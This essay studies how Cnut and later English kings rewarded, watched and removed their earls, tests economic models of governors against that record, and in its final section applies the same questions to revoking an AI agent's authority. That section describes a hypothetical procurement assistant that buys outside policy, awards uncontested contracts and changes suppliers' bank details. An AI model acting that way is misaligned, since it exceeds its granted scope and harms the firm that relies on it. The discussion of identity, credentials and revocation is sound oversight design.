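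### Gifts, rivals and newcomers

Cnut could reward an earl with land, money, a larger region or a better place at court. These gifts held the earl to Cnut's will only if Cnut could take them back or add to them. An estate that came with the office gave the earl a reason to stay loyal, whereas one he could leave to his children rewarded loyalty he had already shown. The king could also lose control by promising too much, as Cnut did in Norway.

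Gifts helped keep an earl loyal if he wanted to get rich, because he could do so by serving the king, but they worked less well if he thought he could gain more from another ruler. Cnut offered the whole kingdom a similar bargain in his letter of 1019–20. He wrote that he had spent his own money to end the Danish attacks, and that there would be no more of them "as long as you support me rightly".

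Rivalry between earls gave the king allies against any one of them. If an earl fell, the others might receive his shires, so they had a reason to report him and little reason to join him. Baxter finds intense rivalry of this kind under Edward, when the king moved shires between earldoms so often that every earl could hope for more. For Cnut's reign we have only hints, such as Eric's part in the killing of Eadric, if the *Encomium* can be trusted.

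Another hint comes from a lawsuit at Worcester. Blanchard notes that Leofwine and Cnut's nephew Hakon attended the same shire meeting there. A member of the royal family could see how Leofwine behaved, though nothing shows that Cnut had put Hakon there to watch him.

Rivalry could also work against the king. Earls who hated each other might refuse to fight together or give him false reports. If one of them defeated all his rivals, the king would have nobody left to set against the winner.

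Cnut strengthened all his other controls by choosing earls with no local following. A newcomer had few kinsmen to hide him, few tenants of his own to arm, and little income if he lost his post. The new men also had no ties to the old dynasty, which made it harder for a rival claimant to find support among the earls. These advantages faded as an earl won followers in his region.

### Information, reward and removal

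The controls did different jobs, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Job | Means | Evidence from Cnut's reign |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the king what was happening | Assemblies, bishops, reeves, people who came to complain | Good for attendance at assemblies and for complaints from churches; poor for reports about earls |
| Giving earls a reason to be loyal | Land, money, rank, marriage | Good for a few marriages and for rank; most evidence on land comes from Edward's reign |
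| Making it possible to remove an earl | Sentences at assemblies, oaths, housecarls, ships, rival earls, the choice of newcomers | Good for the removals themselves; poor for how Cnut enforced them |

Letters and writs do not fit neatly into the table. Cnut used them to tell officers what he wanted, and sometimes what they would lose if they disobeyed, but he needed someone else to tell him the result. The surviving writs suggest he often found out about a problem because the injured party complained. This worked well for an archbishop, who could speak to the king in person. A farmer cheated by an earl would have found it much harder to complain, and a plot between two earls might have had no victim to report it until it was too late.

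The best-attested controls on the earls are the assemblies, which appear in both the charters and the *Chronicle*, and Cnut's written orders, whose texts survive. We know much less about whether the orders worked. The timing of Cnut's outlawries suggests that he may have needed to be in England to learn what an earl had done, or to have enough force to act on it.

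## Did the office stay revocable after Cnut's death?

Kings kept appointing, moving and exiling earls until 1066, and no earl is known to have denied their right to. But kings often lacked the force to make a removal last. Edward the Confessor repeatedly exiled earls, and most of them were back in office within about a year.

### The earls and the succession

Cnut left two sons with a claim to England. Harthacnut, his son by Emma, was in Denmark and could not leave while Magnus of Norway threatened it. Harold Harefoot, his son by Ælfgifu of Northampton, was in England. In the Project Gutenberg translation of the *Chronicle*, Earl Leofric, almost all the thegns north of the Thames and the seamen of London met at Oxford and chose Harold to govern for himself and Harthacnut. Godwine and the leading men of Wessex resisted the choice but could not prevent it. Under a compromise, Emma stayed at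 Winchester with Harthacnut's housecarls and held Wessex for him.

Under Cnut, earls had competed for the king's favour. After his death, two of them led parties that wanted different kings. The paid forces that had made Cnut less dependent on his earls were also divided, with seamen on one side and housecarls on the other.

Godwine could not support an absent king for long. In 1036 Alfred, Emma's son by Æthelred, came to England. Godwine seized him, and his captors blinded him and left him to die at Ely. By the end of 1037 most of England had accepted Harold as king, and Emma had gone into exile.

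Harold died in March 1040, and English envoys invited Harthacnut to take the throne. He brought sixty-two warships and put Godwine on trial for Alfred's death. Godwine said he had acted on Harold's orders. He gave the new king a richly decorated ship and kept his earldom. Bishop Lyfing of Worcester, accused over the same crime, lost his bishopric for about a year. Harthacnut may have believed Godwine, or may have thought an earl of Wessex too dangerous to dismiss.

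### Worcester and Bamburgh, 1041

Harthacnut could still make his earls do unpleasant work. At a time of poor harvests, he raised a tax of more than 21,000 pounds to pay his crews. John of Worcester records that two of the king's housecarls came to collect it in May 1041, and that the townspeople chased them into a tower of the cathedral monastery and killed them.

In November the king sent nearly all his housecarls and a group of earls, including Godwine, Leofric, Siward and Hrani, with orders to kill the men, plunder and burn the city, and devastate the surrounding country. Most people had already fled. Some citizens fortified an island in the Severn and held out until the army offered them peace. The troops ravaged for four days and then burned the city.

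Leofric ravaged Worcester on the king's order, even though it lay in his own region. An earl who was free to ignore the king would surely have refused, as Godwine did when Edward gave him a similar order ten years later. But to refuse, Leofric would have had to defy the housecarls and all the other earls at once.

The same year, Harthacnut promised safety to Eadwulf of Bamburgh, whose family Cnut had probably never been able to replace, and then let Siward kill him. The *Chronicle* calls the king an oath-breaker for it. Siward took over the far north and now held all of Northumbria, so Harthacnut had removed one independent lord by making another earl much stronger.

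### How Edward exiled Godwine's family

Harthacnut died suddenly in June 1042, and Edward, the surviving son of Emma and Æthelred, succeeded him. Edward had lived in Normandy since boyhood and had few followers in England. Blanchard thinks he had to ally himself with the family of either Godwine or Leofric because both were too entrenched for him to remove. He married Godwine's daughter Edith and gave earldoms to her brothers Swein and Harold. *The Apocalypse Approaches I* recounts that Edward took Godwine, Leofric and Siward with him when he confiscated his mother's treasure in 1043.

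The alliance broke down in 1051. The manuscripts of the *Chronicle* disagree about some details, and the one known as E is the most sympathetic to Godwine, but the main steps are clear:

1. Men serving Eustace, count of Boulogne, who was visiting Edward, fought with the people of Dover. About twenty died on each side.
2. Edward ordered Godwine to punish the town, which lay in his earldom. According to manuscript E, Godwine refused to harm his own people.
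3. Godwine, Swein and Harold gathered an army near Gloucester, where the king was, and demanded that he hand over Eustace and his men.
4. Edward sent for Leofric, Siward and his own nephew Earl Ralph. They came, and called out more troops when they saw how serious the quarrel was.
5. Some of the leading men argued that a battle would leave England open to its enemies. The two sides exchanged hostages and agreed to meet in London in late September.
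6. Edward called out the levies again. Godwine reached Southwark, across the river, but his army "continually diminished more and more", in the translation in *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle 1050-1065*.
7. The king made Harold's thegns pledge themselves to him and outlawed Swein. Godwine asked for hostages and a safe conduct before he would appear at court. Edward refused them, and gave the family five days to leave the country.

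Godwine and most of his family sailed to Flanders, while Harold and his brother Leofwine went to Ireland. Edward sent Queen Edith to a nunnery. He gave Harold's earldom to Leofric's son Ælfgar and part of Godwine's to a kinsman named Odda.

Edward removed Godwine's family, the most powerful in England, without a battle because most of the controls Cnut had used against his earls worked in this case. Rival earls supported the king, a summons to court forced Godwine to choose between submission and open revolt, and Harold's followers left him because of the oath that free men owed the king.

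### Why the family came back

In 1052 Edward stationed ships at Sandwich under Ralph and Odda to watch for the exiles. Godwine slipped past them and found support along the coast of Kent and Sussex. The royal ships returned to London for new commanders and crews, but the replacements took so long to arrive that the men went home. Harold raided the coast of Somerset with nine ships from Ireland and then joined his father. They collected more men and provisions as they sailed east, and reached Southwark in September.

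Edward and his earls were waiting with fifty ships and an army. But the soldiers did not want to fight their own countrymen, and both sides again gave hostages. Godwine told a council that he was innocent of the charges. Edward restored him, his wife, and all his sons except Swein, who had gone on pilgrimage to Jerusalem and died on the way home. Edith returned to court. The Norman archbishop of Canterbury, whom the family blamed for the quarrel, fled overseas.

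The other earls had not changed sides, but Edward had a smaller force of his own than Cnut or Harthacnut. He had dismissed the last of his paid ships by 1051, and that year he abolished the tax that supported them. Ending the tax was popular, but without paid ships he depended on crews who could go home.

Godwine could also draw on what the king had given him. Blayney (2019), in *The Tenurial Structure of Hampshire Before and After the Norman Conquest*, agrees with earlier historians that Edward had entrusted much of the defence of the Hampshire and Sussex coast to the family. The family's estates there let it maintain ships and assemble a fleet. Edward could quickly take back the estates, but winning back the loyalty of the sailors and harbour towns was much harder.

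Strickland (2023), in *Rebellion, Resistance and Restoration*, compares the aristocratic rebellions of Edward's reign, with this revolt as the main case, and asks how the participants limited violence. The reluctance to fight helped the king in 1051, when Godwine's men deserted him, and Godwine in 1052, when the king's men would not attack. It also made exile a fairly mild punishment that an earl could hope to reverse.

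Ælfgar regained his earldom by force after Edward exiled him in 1055. The chroniclers disagreed about whether he deserved exile. *The Apocalypse Approaches III* quotes one manuscript of the *Chronicle* in which he is guiltless and another in which he is "almost without guilt". In manuscript E, he confesses to treason before the council. He raised eighteen ships in Ireland, allied with the Welsh king Gruffudd and defeated Earl Ralph outside Hereford, and Edward then reinstated him. Three years later he was exiled again and regained the earldom by force again.

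| Earl | Exile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Swein | 1049, for murdering his cousin Earl Beorn | Edward pardoned him in 1050 |
| Godwine, Swein and Harold | 1051 | Godwine and Harold returned with a fleet in 1052; Swein died abroad |
| Ælfgar | 1055 | He returned the same year with Irish ships and Welsh allies |
| Ælfgar | 1058 | He returned the same year with Welsh help, while a Norwegian fleet was off the coast |
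| Tostig, another of Godwine's sons | 1065, after his subjects rejected him | Edward did not restore him; he died fighting against his brother Harold in 1066 |

### Siward and the revolt against Tostig

We cannot tell whether Edward could have dismissed Siward. The king is not known to have tried, and had little reason to. Siward supported him in 1043 and 1051, and in 1054 invaded Scotland and defeated King Macbeth. By then Siward probably also held Northamptonshire and Huntingdonshire. He knew the north, which Edward hardly ever visited, and had married into the house of Bamburgh.

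When Siward died in 1055, his surviving son, Waltheof, was still young. Edward passed him over and gave Northumbria to Tostig, who had no known family there. Earlier kings had used the same freedom of choice, and Tostig's appointment seemed to work for ten years.

In October 1065 the thegns of Yorkshire and Northumberland marched into York while Tostig was in the south with the king. They killed his housecarls and seized his weapons and treasure. According to John of Worcester, they rebelled because Tostig had imposed a heavy tax and ordered the murder of northern nobles, two of whom were killed in his own chamber while under a promise of peace. The rebels declared Tostig an outlaw and chose Morcar, Ælfgar's younger son, as their earl. Morcar's brother Edwin, now earl of Mercia, joined them with his own men and some Welshmen as they moved south.

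Edward sent Harold to negotiate. According to a life of the king written for Queen Edith, Edward wanted to crush the rebels, but winter was coming and the men around him dreaded a civil war. He gave in, accepted Morcar and confirmed the laws of Cnut, whose reign the rebels evidently thought was better governed. Tostig blamed Harold for the revolt and left for Flanders.

As in Norway thirty years earlier, the people had driven out a governor the king wanted to keep. But the Norwegians had brought in a new king, while the Northumbrians forced Edward to appoint a new earl and still accepted that the appointment was his to make.

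### Were the earls richer than the king?

Domesday Book gives most estates a yearly value, roughly the income the lord could expect from them. In *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, Baxter and Lewis used these values to estimate what each landholder had in 1066.

| Holder in 1066 | Land, in pounds a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| King Edward | 8,230 | 12% |
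| Queen Edith | 1,563 | 2% |
| The rest of Godwine's family | 5,800 | 8% |
| Leofric's family | 2,723 | 4% |
| All landholders | 71,125 | 100% |

On these figures the king was richer than either family, even if we count Edith with her brothers. Fleming held the opposite view, based on totals of about £7,700 for Godwine's family and £5,940 for the king. She concluded that if Edward had approved of the family's rise, "he was a fool", and that if he had just put up with it, he was not fully in control.

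Much of the disagreement is about manors that owed the "farm of one night", originally enough food and drink to support the king and his household for a night. Domesday often gives no money value for this payment, and Fleming counted each one as £105. John Grassi, another historian, used £100 in the south, £50 in the midlands and £10 in East Anglia, because the recorded payments varied so much by region. According to Blayney, Baxter calculated that Fleming's flat rate understated the king's total by about £400 and overstated that of Godwine's family by about £2,100. Correcting for that alone gives the king about £6,340 and the family about £5,600, which puts the king ahead of the family instead of behind it.

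The higher figure for the king also calls for some caution. Blayney notes that Domesday names Edward as holder of only 236 estates, worth £4,490. Historians have assigned him more than 500 others, either because they were recognizably royal manors or because William the Conqueror held them in 1086 and no earlier owner is recorded. PASE, the online database behind the estimate, still describes its list as provisional in *Edward 15*.

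Baxter and Lewis also find support in Grassi's total of £8,164, which is within 1% of theirs. But in Blayney's breakdown, only £6,596 of Grassi's total came from land, and the rest came from sources such as tolls and fines. Counting only land, Grassi's figure makes the king richer than Godwine's family if Edith's estates are left out, but poorer if they are included. Blayney thinks most of her estates were really royal land, which would mean counting them as the king's.

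Another problem is that Domesday credits dead and exiled earls with land in 1066. Godwine had been dead for thirteen years and Tostig was abroad, yet Domesday lists them with land worth about £1,300 a year between them. Blayney thinks most of these estates had gone back to King Edward, who kept them separate as land for earls. These and Ælfgar's estates may have added about £2,000 to Edward's income.

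The king was probably the richest landholder, though by how much is uncertain. But Edward's defeat in 1052 shows that greater wealth did not guarantee he could keep an earl out of office. He had confiscated the estates of Godwin's family in 1051, so the gap between his wealth and theirs had never been wider, yet he still had to restore the family the next year.

### Were they too strong to remove?

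On one reading, Cnut was responsible because he created very large earldoms, and the men he put in charge of them founded families that later kings could not do without. Blanchard suggests that the power Cnut gave Godwine may eventually have led to the fall of Anglo-Saxon England.

What happened to official land gives some support for this. Blayney notes that Godwine's widow, Gytha, apparently kept Nether Wallop, a Hampshire manor that came with the third penny of six hundreds and had probably belonged to the earldom. Fleming found that Harold still had official estates in Essex a dozen years after giving up his duties there. If these readings are right, land that came with the office was starting to look like family property.

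The extent of Edward's control over the family in his later years is also doubtful. *Royal Disappointment*, a review in History Today, points out that the *Chronicle* describes the brothers' wars and embassies as their own initiatives. The phrase "at the king's command" comes from John of Worcester, who may simply have assumed that earls acted on royal orders.

In *Lordship and Power in Late Anglo-Saxon England*, Baxter argues that earls remained insecure throughout. Exile and the frequent reshuffling of shires fit this well, as does the fate of Tostig's land. Blayney thinks Tostig forfeited even the private estates his father had provided for him, and Baxter and Lewis think Harold, Edwin and Morcar shared out much of the land in his earldom within weeks. Still, Baxter and Lewis accept that some earls were "over-mighty", and find that the Conqueror had about twice Edward's landed income and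 a much bigger lead over his richest subjects than Edward had.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Baxter's is strongest on the king's right to remove an earl and the other is strongest on his means of doing it. The king kept that right through every crisis. Even after Godwine came back with a fleet, he cleared himself before a council and received his earldom from King Edward. Ælfgar also fought his way back, but only Edward could give him his office.

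Edward had no standing fleet, so he could remove an earl only if the other earls helped him and the levies were willing to fight. He could keep an exiled earl out only if no foreign ruler lent the earl ships. All the earls he exiled found refuge. Cnut's English earls had had fewer foreign rulers to turn to.

Cnut may be only partly to blame for this. None of Godwine's sons was an earl when Cnut died. Edward gave earldoms to five of them, and by about 1057 they held every major earldom except Mercia. Only Leofric's family was still strong enough to counter them, and in 1065 it sided with the rebels. Edward died the following January, and Harold became king.

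## What do economic models of governors predict, and does Cnut's reign fit?

A governor whom the king cannot watch has a reason to behave if his post is worth more to him than anything he could gain by abusing it. Economists have built models on this idea to predict how rulers will pay, choose and dismiss their deputies. Some of the predictions match what Cnut did, but only loosely, because no source records what his earls earned, how much they could have stolen, or how likely Cnut was to find out.

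### What it costs to keep a governor honest

Suppose a governor earns w each year and values a pound due next year at δ pounds now, where δ is between 0 and 1. He has one chance to abuse his power in secret, perhaps by keeping fines that belong to the king, and would gain b from it. The king discovers the abuse with probability p. If he does, he dismisses the governor, who then earns nothing.

The governor gets this year's pay whether he cheats or not. If he cheats, he risks his pay for every later year, which is worth δw + δ²w + δ³w and so on, a sum that comes to δw/(1 − δ). He gains b for certain and loses this future income with probability p, so honesty pays if

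b ≤ pδw/(1 − δ).

His pay must therefore be at least b(1 − δ)/(pδ). If the abuse would bring him 6, the condition gives these results:

| Chance of discovery (p) | Weight on next year (δ) | Lowest pay that keeps him honest (w) | Value of his future pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | about 2.7 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | about 13.3 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 24 | 24 |

When the chance of discovering a governor's theft falls from one in four to one in twenty, the pay needed to deter it rises fivefold. A king who goes abroad and hears less about his governor must therefore pay him more or tolerate more theft.

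In the last row the king watches as closely as in the first, but the governor doubts that his job will last. A new king may not keep the old one's promises, so a governor who expects the king to die gives less weight to next year. If that weight is normally 0.9, a fall to 0.5 means he sees about a 44% chance that the promises will lapse within the year. His pay must then be nine times as high.

Strictly, w is the difference between what the governor earns in office and what he would have after losing it. Estates that came with an earldom count towards w, but family land counts only if the king would seize that too. An earl who can expect a comfortable exile has less to fear from dismissal, so the king must pay him more to keep him honest.

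Open revolt needs a separate condition, because the king sees it at once and the chance of discovery no longer matters. Let D be what the governor expects to gain by rebelling, allowing for the chance that he loses. He stays loyal if his post, including this year's pay, is worth at least that much:

w/(1 − δ) ≥ D.

In the first row of the table, the post is worth about 27. If D were 40, pay of 2.7 would stop the governor from stealing, but it would take pay of 4 to stop him from rebelling. Better informers could reduce the pay needed to prevent theft, but not the pay needed to prevent rebellion. To reduce the latter, the king has to make revolt less promising, for example by appointing men with no following.

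Ulf, the governor most likely to have rebelled against Cnut, could seek help from the kings of Norway and Sweden, so his D was probably high. Godwine had no such allies in 1018. This fits the condition, but historians estimate each man's chances already knowing how his career turned out.

The evidence on δ is weaker. No source reports that English earls grew restless towards the end of the reign, but Cnut was probably only about forty when he died, so they may not have expected his death. Eilaf's flight in 1035, if the Welsh chroniclers are right, suggests that one earl thought his position depended on Cnut personally.

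### Late rewards and entry fees

Gary Becker and George Stigler published an influential version of the honesty condition in 1974. The economist Roger Myerson explains their result in *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009). For an official to stay honest, the rewards he would forfeit if caught must be worth at least the gain from abuse divided by the chance of discovery. The last column of the table gives this minimum, which is 24 when the gain is 6 and the chance of discovery is 0.25, and 120 when the chance falls to 0.05.

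Becker and Stigler also showed how a state could get more honesty for the same money by paying officials later. An official who will receive an estate after ten years of good service can lose it in any of those years. If he receives it in the first year, the promise no longer influences him. They suggested that new officials might pay an entry fee or post a bond, which the state would return with interest if they retired with a clean record.

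Myerson points out that the bond is flawed because a ruler who also judges his officials can profit by convicting an honest one and selling the post again.

No source describes anyone buying an earldom from Cnut. The heriot fell due at an earl's death whether he had served well or badly, so it did not work like a bond.

Late rewards are easier to find. Godwine began with part of Wessex and later received the rest, and Leofric was almost certainly a sheriff before he became an earl. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), Myerson gives a financial reason for promoting such men. The state already owes them for past service, so one high office can both settle that debt and motivate them in future.

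But Cnut gave Thorkell and Eric large regions at the start of his reign. He may have been rewarding them for their help in the war, in which case the gifts came late if we count the two men as soldiers, but early if we count them as governors. A historian could make either description fit.

### Myerson's model of governors

In *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, Myerson (2015) studies a ruler who has to prevent both hidden corruption and open revolt, and whose own promises are doubtful. Myerson explained how an earlier version of the model works in the 2009 lecture.

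The ruler cannot see whether a governor is corrupt. He sees only crises in the province, which sometimes happen under honest governors but happen more often under corrupt ones. He tracks the future rewards he owes the governor, which Myerson calls the governor's credit, and reduces this credit after each crisis.

Some invented numbers illustrate the scheme. Suppose corruption brings a governor 6 a year and revolt is worth 40 to him. Suppose also that an honest governor has an average of one crisis every ten years and a corrupt one has four.

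1. Corruption adds 0.3 crises a year. To cancel the gain of 6, each crisis must cost the governor 6/0.3, or 20, in credit.
2. He will rebel if a crisis leaves him with less than 40. He therefore needs at least 60 beforehand, and a new governor starts with that amount.
3. If he has less than 80 when a crisis comes, the ruler cannot simply deduct 20, because the next crisis would then drive him to revolt. The ruler calls him to court, where he cannot rebel, and puts him on trial.
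4. A governor who arrives with 60 has a two-thirds chance of keeping his post and his 60, and a one-third chance of losing everything. On average he is left with 40, which is just enough to make him come to court instead of rebelling.
5. At first the ruler pays him nothing in cash. His credit grows with interest, plus 2 a year to make up for crises that are only bad luck. If interest is 10%, he passes 80 after a little over two years without a crisis, and 200 after about ten.
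6. Once his credit reaches the most that he trusts the ruler to owe, the ruler starts paying him. If that limit is 200, he receives 22 a year.

The outcome of the trial has to be uncertain. A governor who knew that a crisis meant dismissal would rebel as soon as one happened. And if he knew he would be forgiven, he would have less reason to prevent crises.

The ruler defers payment because a governor with a large credit has more to lose, and that credit is further above the range where crises lead to trials. Each dismissal is expensive because the ruler must promise the next governor at least 60 as well.

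At the trial, however, the ruler would rather convict. He will owe 60 whether he keeps the old governor or appoints a new one, but the new one will pay him for the post. Governors will therefore trust him only if other powerful men watch the trial and would stop serving him if he cheated. If governors didn't trust him to pay the full 60, no scheme could prevent both corruption and revolt.

This is also how an aristocracy forms. Seven crises in quick succession would bring a governor with 200 down to 60, and he would face trial only after an eighth, so he will not lose his post over a few bad years. The ruler also owes him a fortune. In the 2024 paper, Myerson adds that rulers can postpone rewards even beyond an official's death by favouring his children, so the governing elite tends to become hereditary.

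### Were Cnut's new earls in the most danger?

With these numbers, a new governor has a one-in-three chance of dismissal if a crisis comes immediately, and that chance falls as his credit grows. The three English earls whom Cnut certainly removed had each served him for only a few years. The only report that he removed another earl after 1023 is the doubtful one about Hakon.

But when Cnut was a new king, all his earls were new to his service. A conqueror who simply got rid of men he distrusted would leave the same pattern. Earls appointed later, such as Leofric and Siward, are a better test, and no source reports that either was ever in danger under Cnut. Two men are too few to count against the model, since either could have avoided a crisis by luck.

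The model also implies that dismissals follow visible trouble in the province and a trial that the governor might win. Cnut outlawed Æthelweard at a council, so there were probably witnesses. But no source describes a crisis in the regions of Eadric, Æthelweard or Thorkell just before their removal, or a trial that any of them might have won. There were too few removals to tell whether Cnut's decisions were partly random.

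Godwine's and Leofric's families held high office for a long time, which is the closest match to Myerson's model. But Myerson wrote the model to explain why aristocracies form, so one more aristocracy is weak support for it. The details fit less well, since earls probably had income from land and fines from the start, not just a promise of future rewards.

Cnut also made little use of rotation, a common way to keep governors from becoming entrenched. According to Myerson's 2024 paper, rulers have often moved governors between provinces at regular intervals to remind people that they owed obedience to whoever the ruler appointed, rather than to one particular man. Cnut sent Thorkell and Hakon from English regions to Scandinavian kingdoms, but he left Godwine in Wessex for about seventeen years.

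A ruler who regularly moves his governors gives them little reason to care about a province's future. Myerson argues that empires have therefore needed local landowners who stayed and could appeal to the ruler against a governor. English thegns played some of this role in the shire courts. Cnut left Godwine in Wessex, which gave the earl a long-term interest in the province but also let him build a following there.

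### Why would anyone trust the king?

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains how a court makes a ruler's promises believable. In the model, a ruler collects an island's revenue and has to defeat a series of challengers. Captains will fight for him only if they expect him to pay them after the victory, when he needs them less.

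If the ruler deals with each captain separately, he can cheat one without the others finding out, so he can make believable promises to only a few of them. If the captains meet at court and would all desert him once he cheated any one of them, they have the power to bring him down. That makes his promises believable to more captains, so he can recruit a larger force.

Norway seems to fit this model well, if Snorri is right about what Cnut promised. The chiefs Einar and Kalf resemble the captains in this model more than the governors in the later one, since they turned to another king after Cnut gave them less than he had promised for their support.

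The evidence from England is less clear. Cnut presumably paid the soldiers he sent home in 1018, but the fall of Eadric and Thorkell should have alarmed his other earls. No source reports that they deserted him. They may have thought he had treated both men fairly, or they may have had nowhere else to go. Either explanation would be consistent with the model, so the English evidence is a weak test of it.

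### Able governors or loyal ones?

In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled which deputies a ruler should choose. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls this the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a capable minister is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler will succeed, and therefore when to betray him. A ruler in a weak position may prefer a less capable minister who cannot tell when a plot will succeed.

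Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chances of survival. A subordinate with good prospects under the next ruler has less reason to protect the current one.

On Egorov and Sonin's account, Cnut should have avoided able men when he was weakest, but he did nearly the opposite. In 1017 he gave regions to Thorkell and Eric, two famous commanders, and to Eadric, who had been skilled at timing his changes of side. Cnut may have had little choice, because he still needed experienced men and could not yet remove Eadric.

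The removals of Eadric and Thorkell fit the theory better, as does the rise of men like Godwine, who owed their careers to Cnut. But Godwine was capable, as his return from exile in 1052 showed. He was safe for Cnut because he had no independent power at first. Zakharov's version fits Godwine better than Egorov and Sonin's, since the old dynasty had no obvious reason to keep him on if Cnut fell.

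Cnut's choice of Svein for Norway is the clearest case of the trade-off. Einar and Kalf knew the country and had followers there, but they had already deserted one king. Svein and his mother, Ælfgifu, were unlikely to betray Cnut, but they could not hold Norway. They look incompetent mainly because they failed, though, and Einar or Kalf might have failed as well.

In a newer model by Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the deputy can try to become the ruler himself. No source proves that any English earl planned to replace Cnut, although John of Worcester thought Cnut feared that Hakon would try.

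### Ruling through a local power

Sometimes a ruler leaves a region to a local leader he did not choose, as Cnut probably did with the house of Bamburgh. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models this arrangement. A government relies on a local leader to prevent disturbances such as riots or tax evasion. After a large disturbance, it cannot tell whether the leader was negligent or unlucky. It can intervene by force, but this hurts both sides.

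If the government could bind itself for good, its best threat would be permanent intervention. That threat is not credible, because intervening also leaves the government worse off. It will intervene only if it expects the leader to cooperate again afterwards. The model therefore predicts repeated but temporary interventions, with cooperation having to resume sooner when the force is harsher.

Padró i Miquel and Yared compare their results with the early Roman Empire, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the wars in Chechnya. Cnut's reign offers no similar case. No source describes him ravaging the far north to punish the lords of Bamburgh. Harthacnut's attack on Worcester was brief and severe, as the model predicts, but he was punishing the townspeople, not their earl.

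The absence of punitive raids does not refute the model either. The annals record little about the north, and Cnut may have asked so little of Bamburgh that its lords had no reason to disobey.

### Could local people have kept an earl honest?

A ruler can also let the people of a province restrain its governor. In *Building a New Imperial State*, Gailmard (2017) argues that the English Crown accepted a separation of powers in its American colonies so that settlers could do this. Governors tended to take more from settlers than the Crown wanted. Settlers who expected this would invest less, which left less for the Crown. If settlers could limit what the governor took, and the returns on investment were moderately high, the colony would grow and the Crown would be better off. Gailmard later extended the argument in a book on how the Crown managed the companies, proprietors and officials who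 governed for it.

Myerson's 2024 paper describes a different arrangement in Spanish America, where settlers' town councils could appeal against a governor to a regional court of professional judges. The judges exercised their powers as a group, so they could also watch one another.

In England, the thegns of the shire court could have restrained an earl, and so could churches by complaining to the king. But Cnut inherited the shire courts, and no source suggests that he kept them to encourage investment or that people invested more because of them. Nobody has the figures to tell whether the returns were high enough for Gailmard's argument to apply.

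A ruler who hears about abuse may also ignore it. Myerson (2021), in *Local agency costs of political centralization*, imagines a town where an official's spending on public services determines how many residents' businesses succeed. In a town of 2,500 people, the share that succeeds would usually be within about one percentage point of what his spending should produce. The residents together therefore know almost exactly how well he has served them, and the ruler can ask them at no cost. But if the official gives the ruler part of what he steals, the ruler has no reason to dismiss him. Myerson concludes that residents need some power of their own to punish officials.

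In 1027 Cnut banned extortion by reeves, even for his own benefit, which suggests that he recognized part of this problem. But he gave their victims no power to dismiss them. Norwegian farmers had no lawful way to remove Svein, who was collecting dues for Cnut's family, so they got rid of him by refusing to fight for him.

### One outlawry, several explanations

These models can all easily explain Thorkell's fall. Cnut may have come home in 1020, discovered that Thorkell had abused his position, and dismissed him, as Becker and Stigler would expect. He may have owed Thorkell so much that he looked for an excuse to cancel the debt, the temptation Myerson describes. On Egorov and Sonin's account, Thorkell was too able to be a safe deputy. The two men were reconciled two years later, which would also fit Padró i Miquel and Yared's temporary punishments.

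Each explanation depends on something we do not know, such as whether Thorkell had done anything wrong or what Cnut had promised him. The settlement of 1023 raises another difficulty, because when Cnut and Thorkell put their sons in each other's care, they look more like two armed men making a bargain than an employer rehiring an official. *Feudal political economy*, a study of kingdoms in which nobles had their own armed forces, points out that earlier models, including Myerson's of 2008, do not explicitly include bargaining between elites.

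One of the viziers model's two creators calls it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. The model can suggest what to look for in Cnut's reign, such as who could offer a discontented earl a better future. To test one model properly, we would need to decide in advance what would count against it, then apply it to the governors of many kings. Cnut's thirteen governors are too few, and we do not know how several of them left office.

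## How is authority given to AI agents and taken back?

Cnut outlawed Æthelweard at a great council and needed people willing to enforce the sentence. A firm can withdraw an AI agent's authority by changing a few computer records. By then, though, the agent may have passed some of its authority to other programs or queued orders that will run without it.

Suppose a manufacturer runs the same purchasing agent in forty departments. In the research laboratory, the agent may buy from approved suppliers, spending up to £10,000 an order and £50,000 a month. It delegates part of its work to three other AI agents, called sub-agents. One collects quotes, one places orders and one books deliveries. At 2 p.m. one Thursday, the firm discovers that the purchasing agent has been overpaying in several departments and withdraws its authority in all of them.

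### Identity, and whom the agent acts for

The firm must first be able to tell its forty agents apart. They run the same software on the same model, and Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, note that there is no reliable way to pick out one agent among thousands of identical ones. They propose identifying each agent by a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited delegation from a responsible person. A separate key for each copy would be enough to distinguish the laboratory's agent from the other thirty-nine. The model fingerprint and the behaviour record are meant to catch someone who secretly swaps the model behind the key.

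Many users skip this step and let the agent log in as them. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common. When the agent does this, a supplier's website can't tell it from the employee, and the firm can't prove afterwards which of them placed an order.

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry connects a procurement assistant to an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant has bought items outside company policy, awarded contracts without competition and renewed others at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details, which the finance system approved automatically. The case shows why a firm should not simply reuse an account that already works.

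An identity establishes which agent is acting, but not whether it has any right to act. The firm also needs a record of who granted the authority and for what purpose. In the laboratory, this record would link the agent to the head of the laboratory, who has a purchasing budget from the firm. Bucci, Caballero and Karp explain in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that the record has to end with a person or an institution because nobody can usefully punish an agent.

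### A credential with limits

The agent proves its authority with a credential, usually a token, a piece of data it presents with each request. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a user can let a program act for them without giving it their password. The token has a scope and an expiry time. The laboratory agent's token might allow it to read catalogues and place orders of up to £10,000 until 6 p.m. that day. It would not cover changes to bank details.

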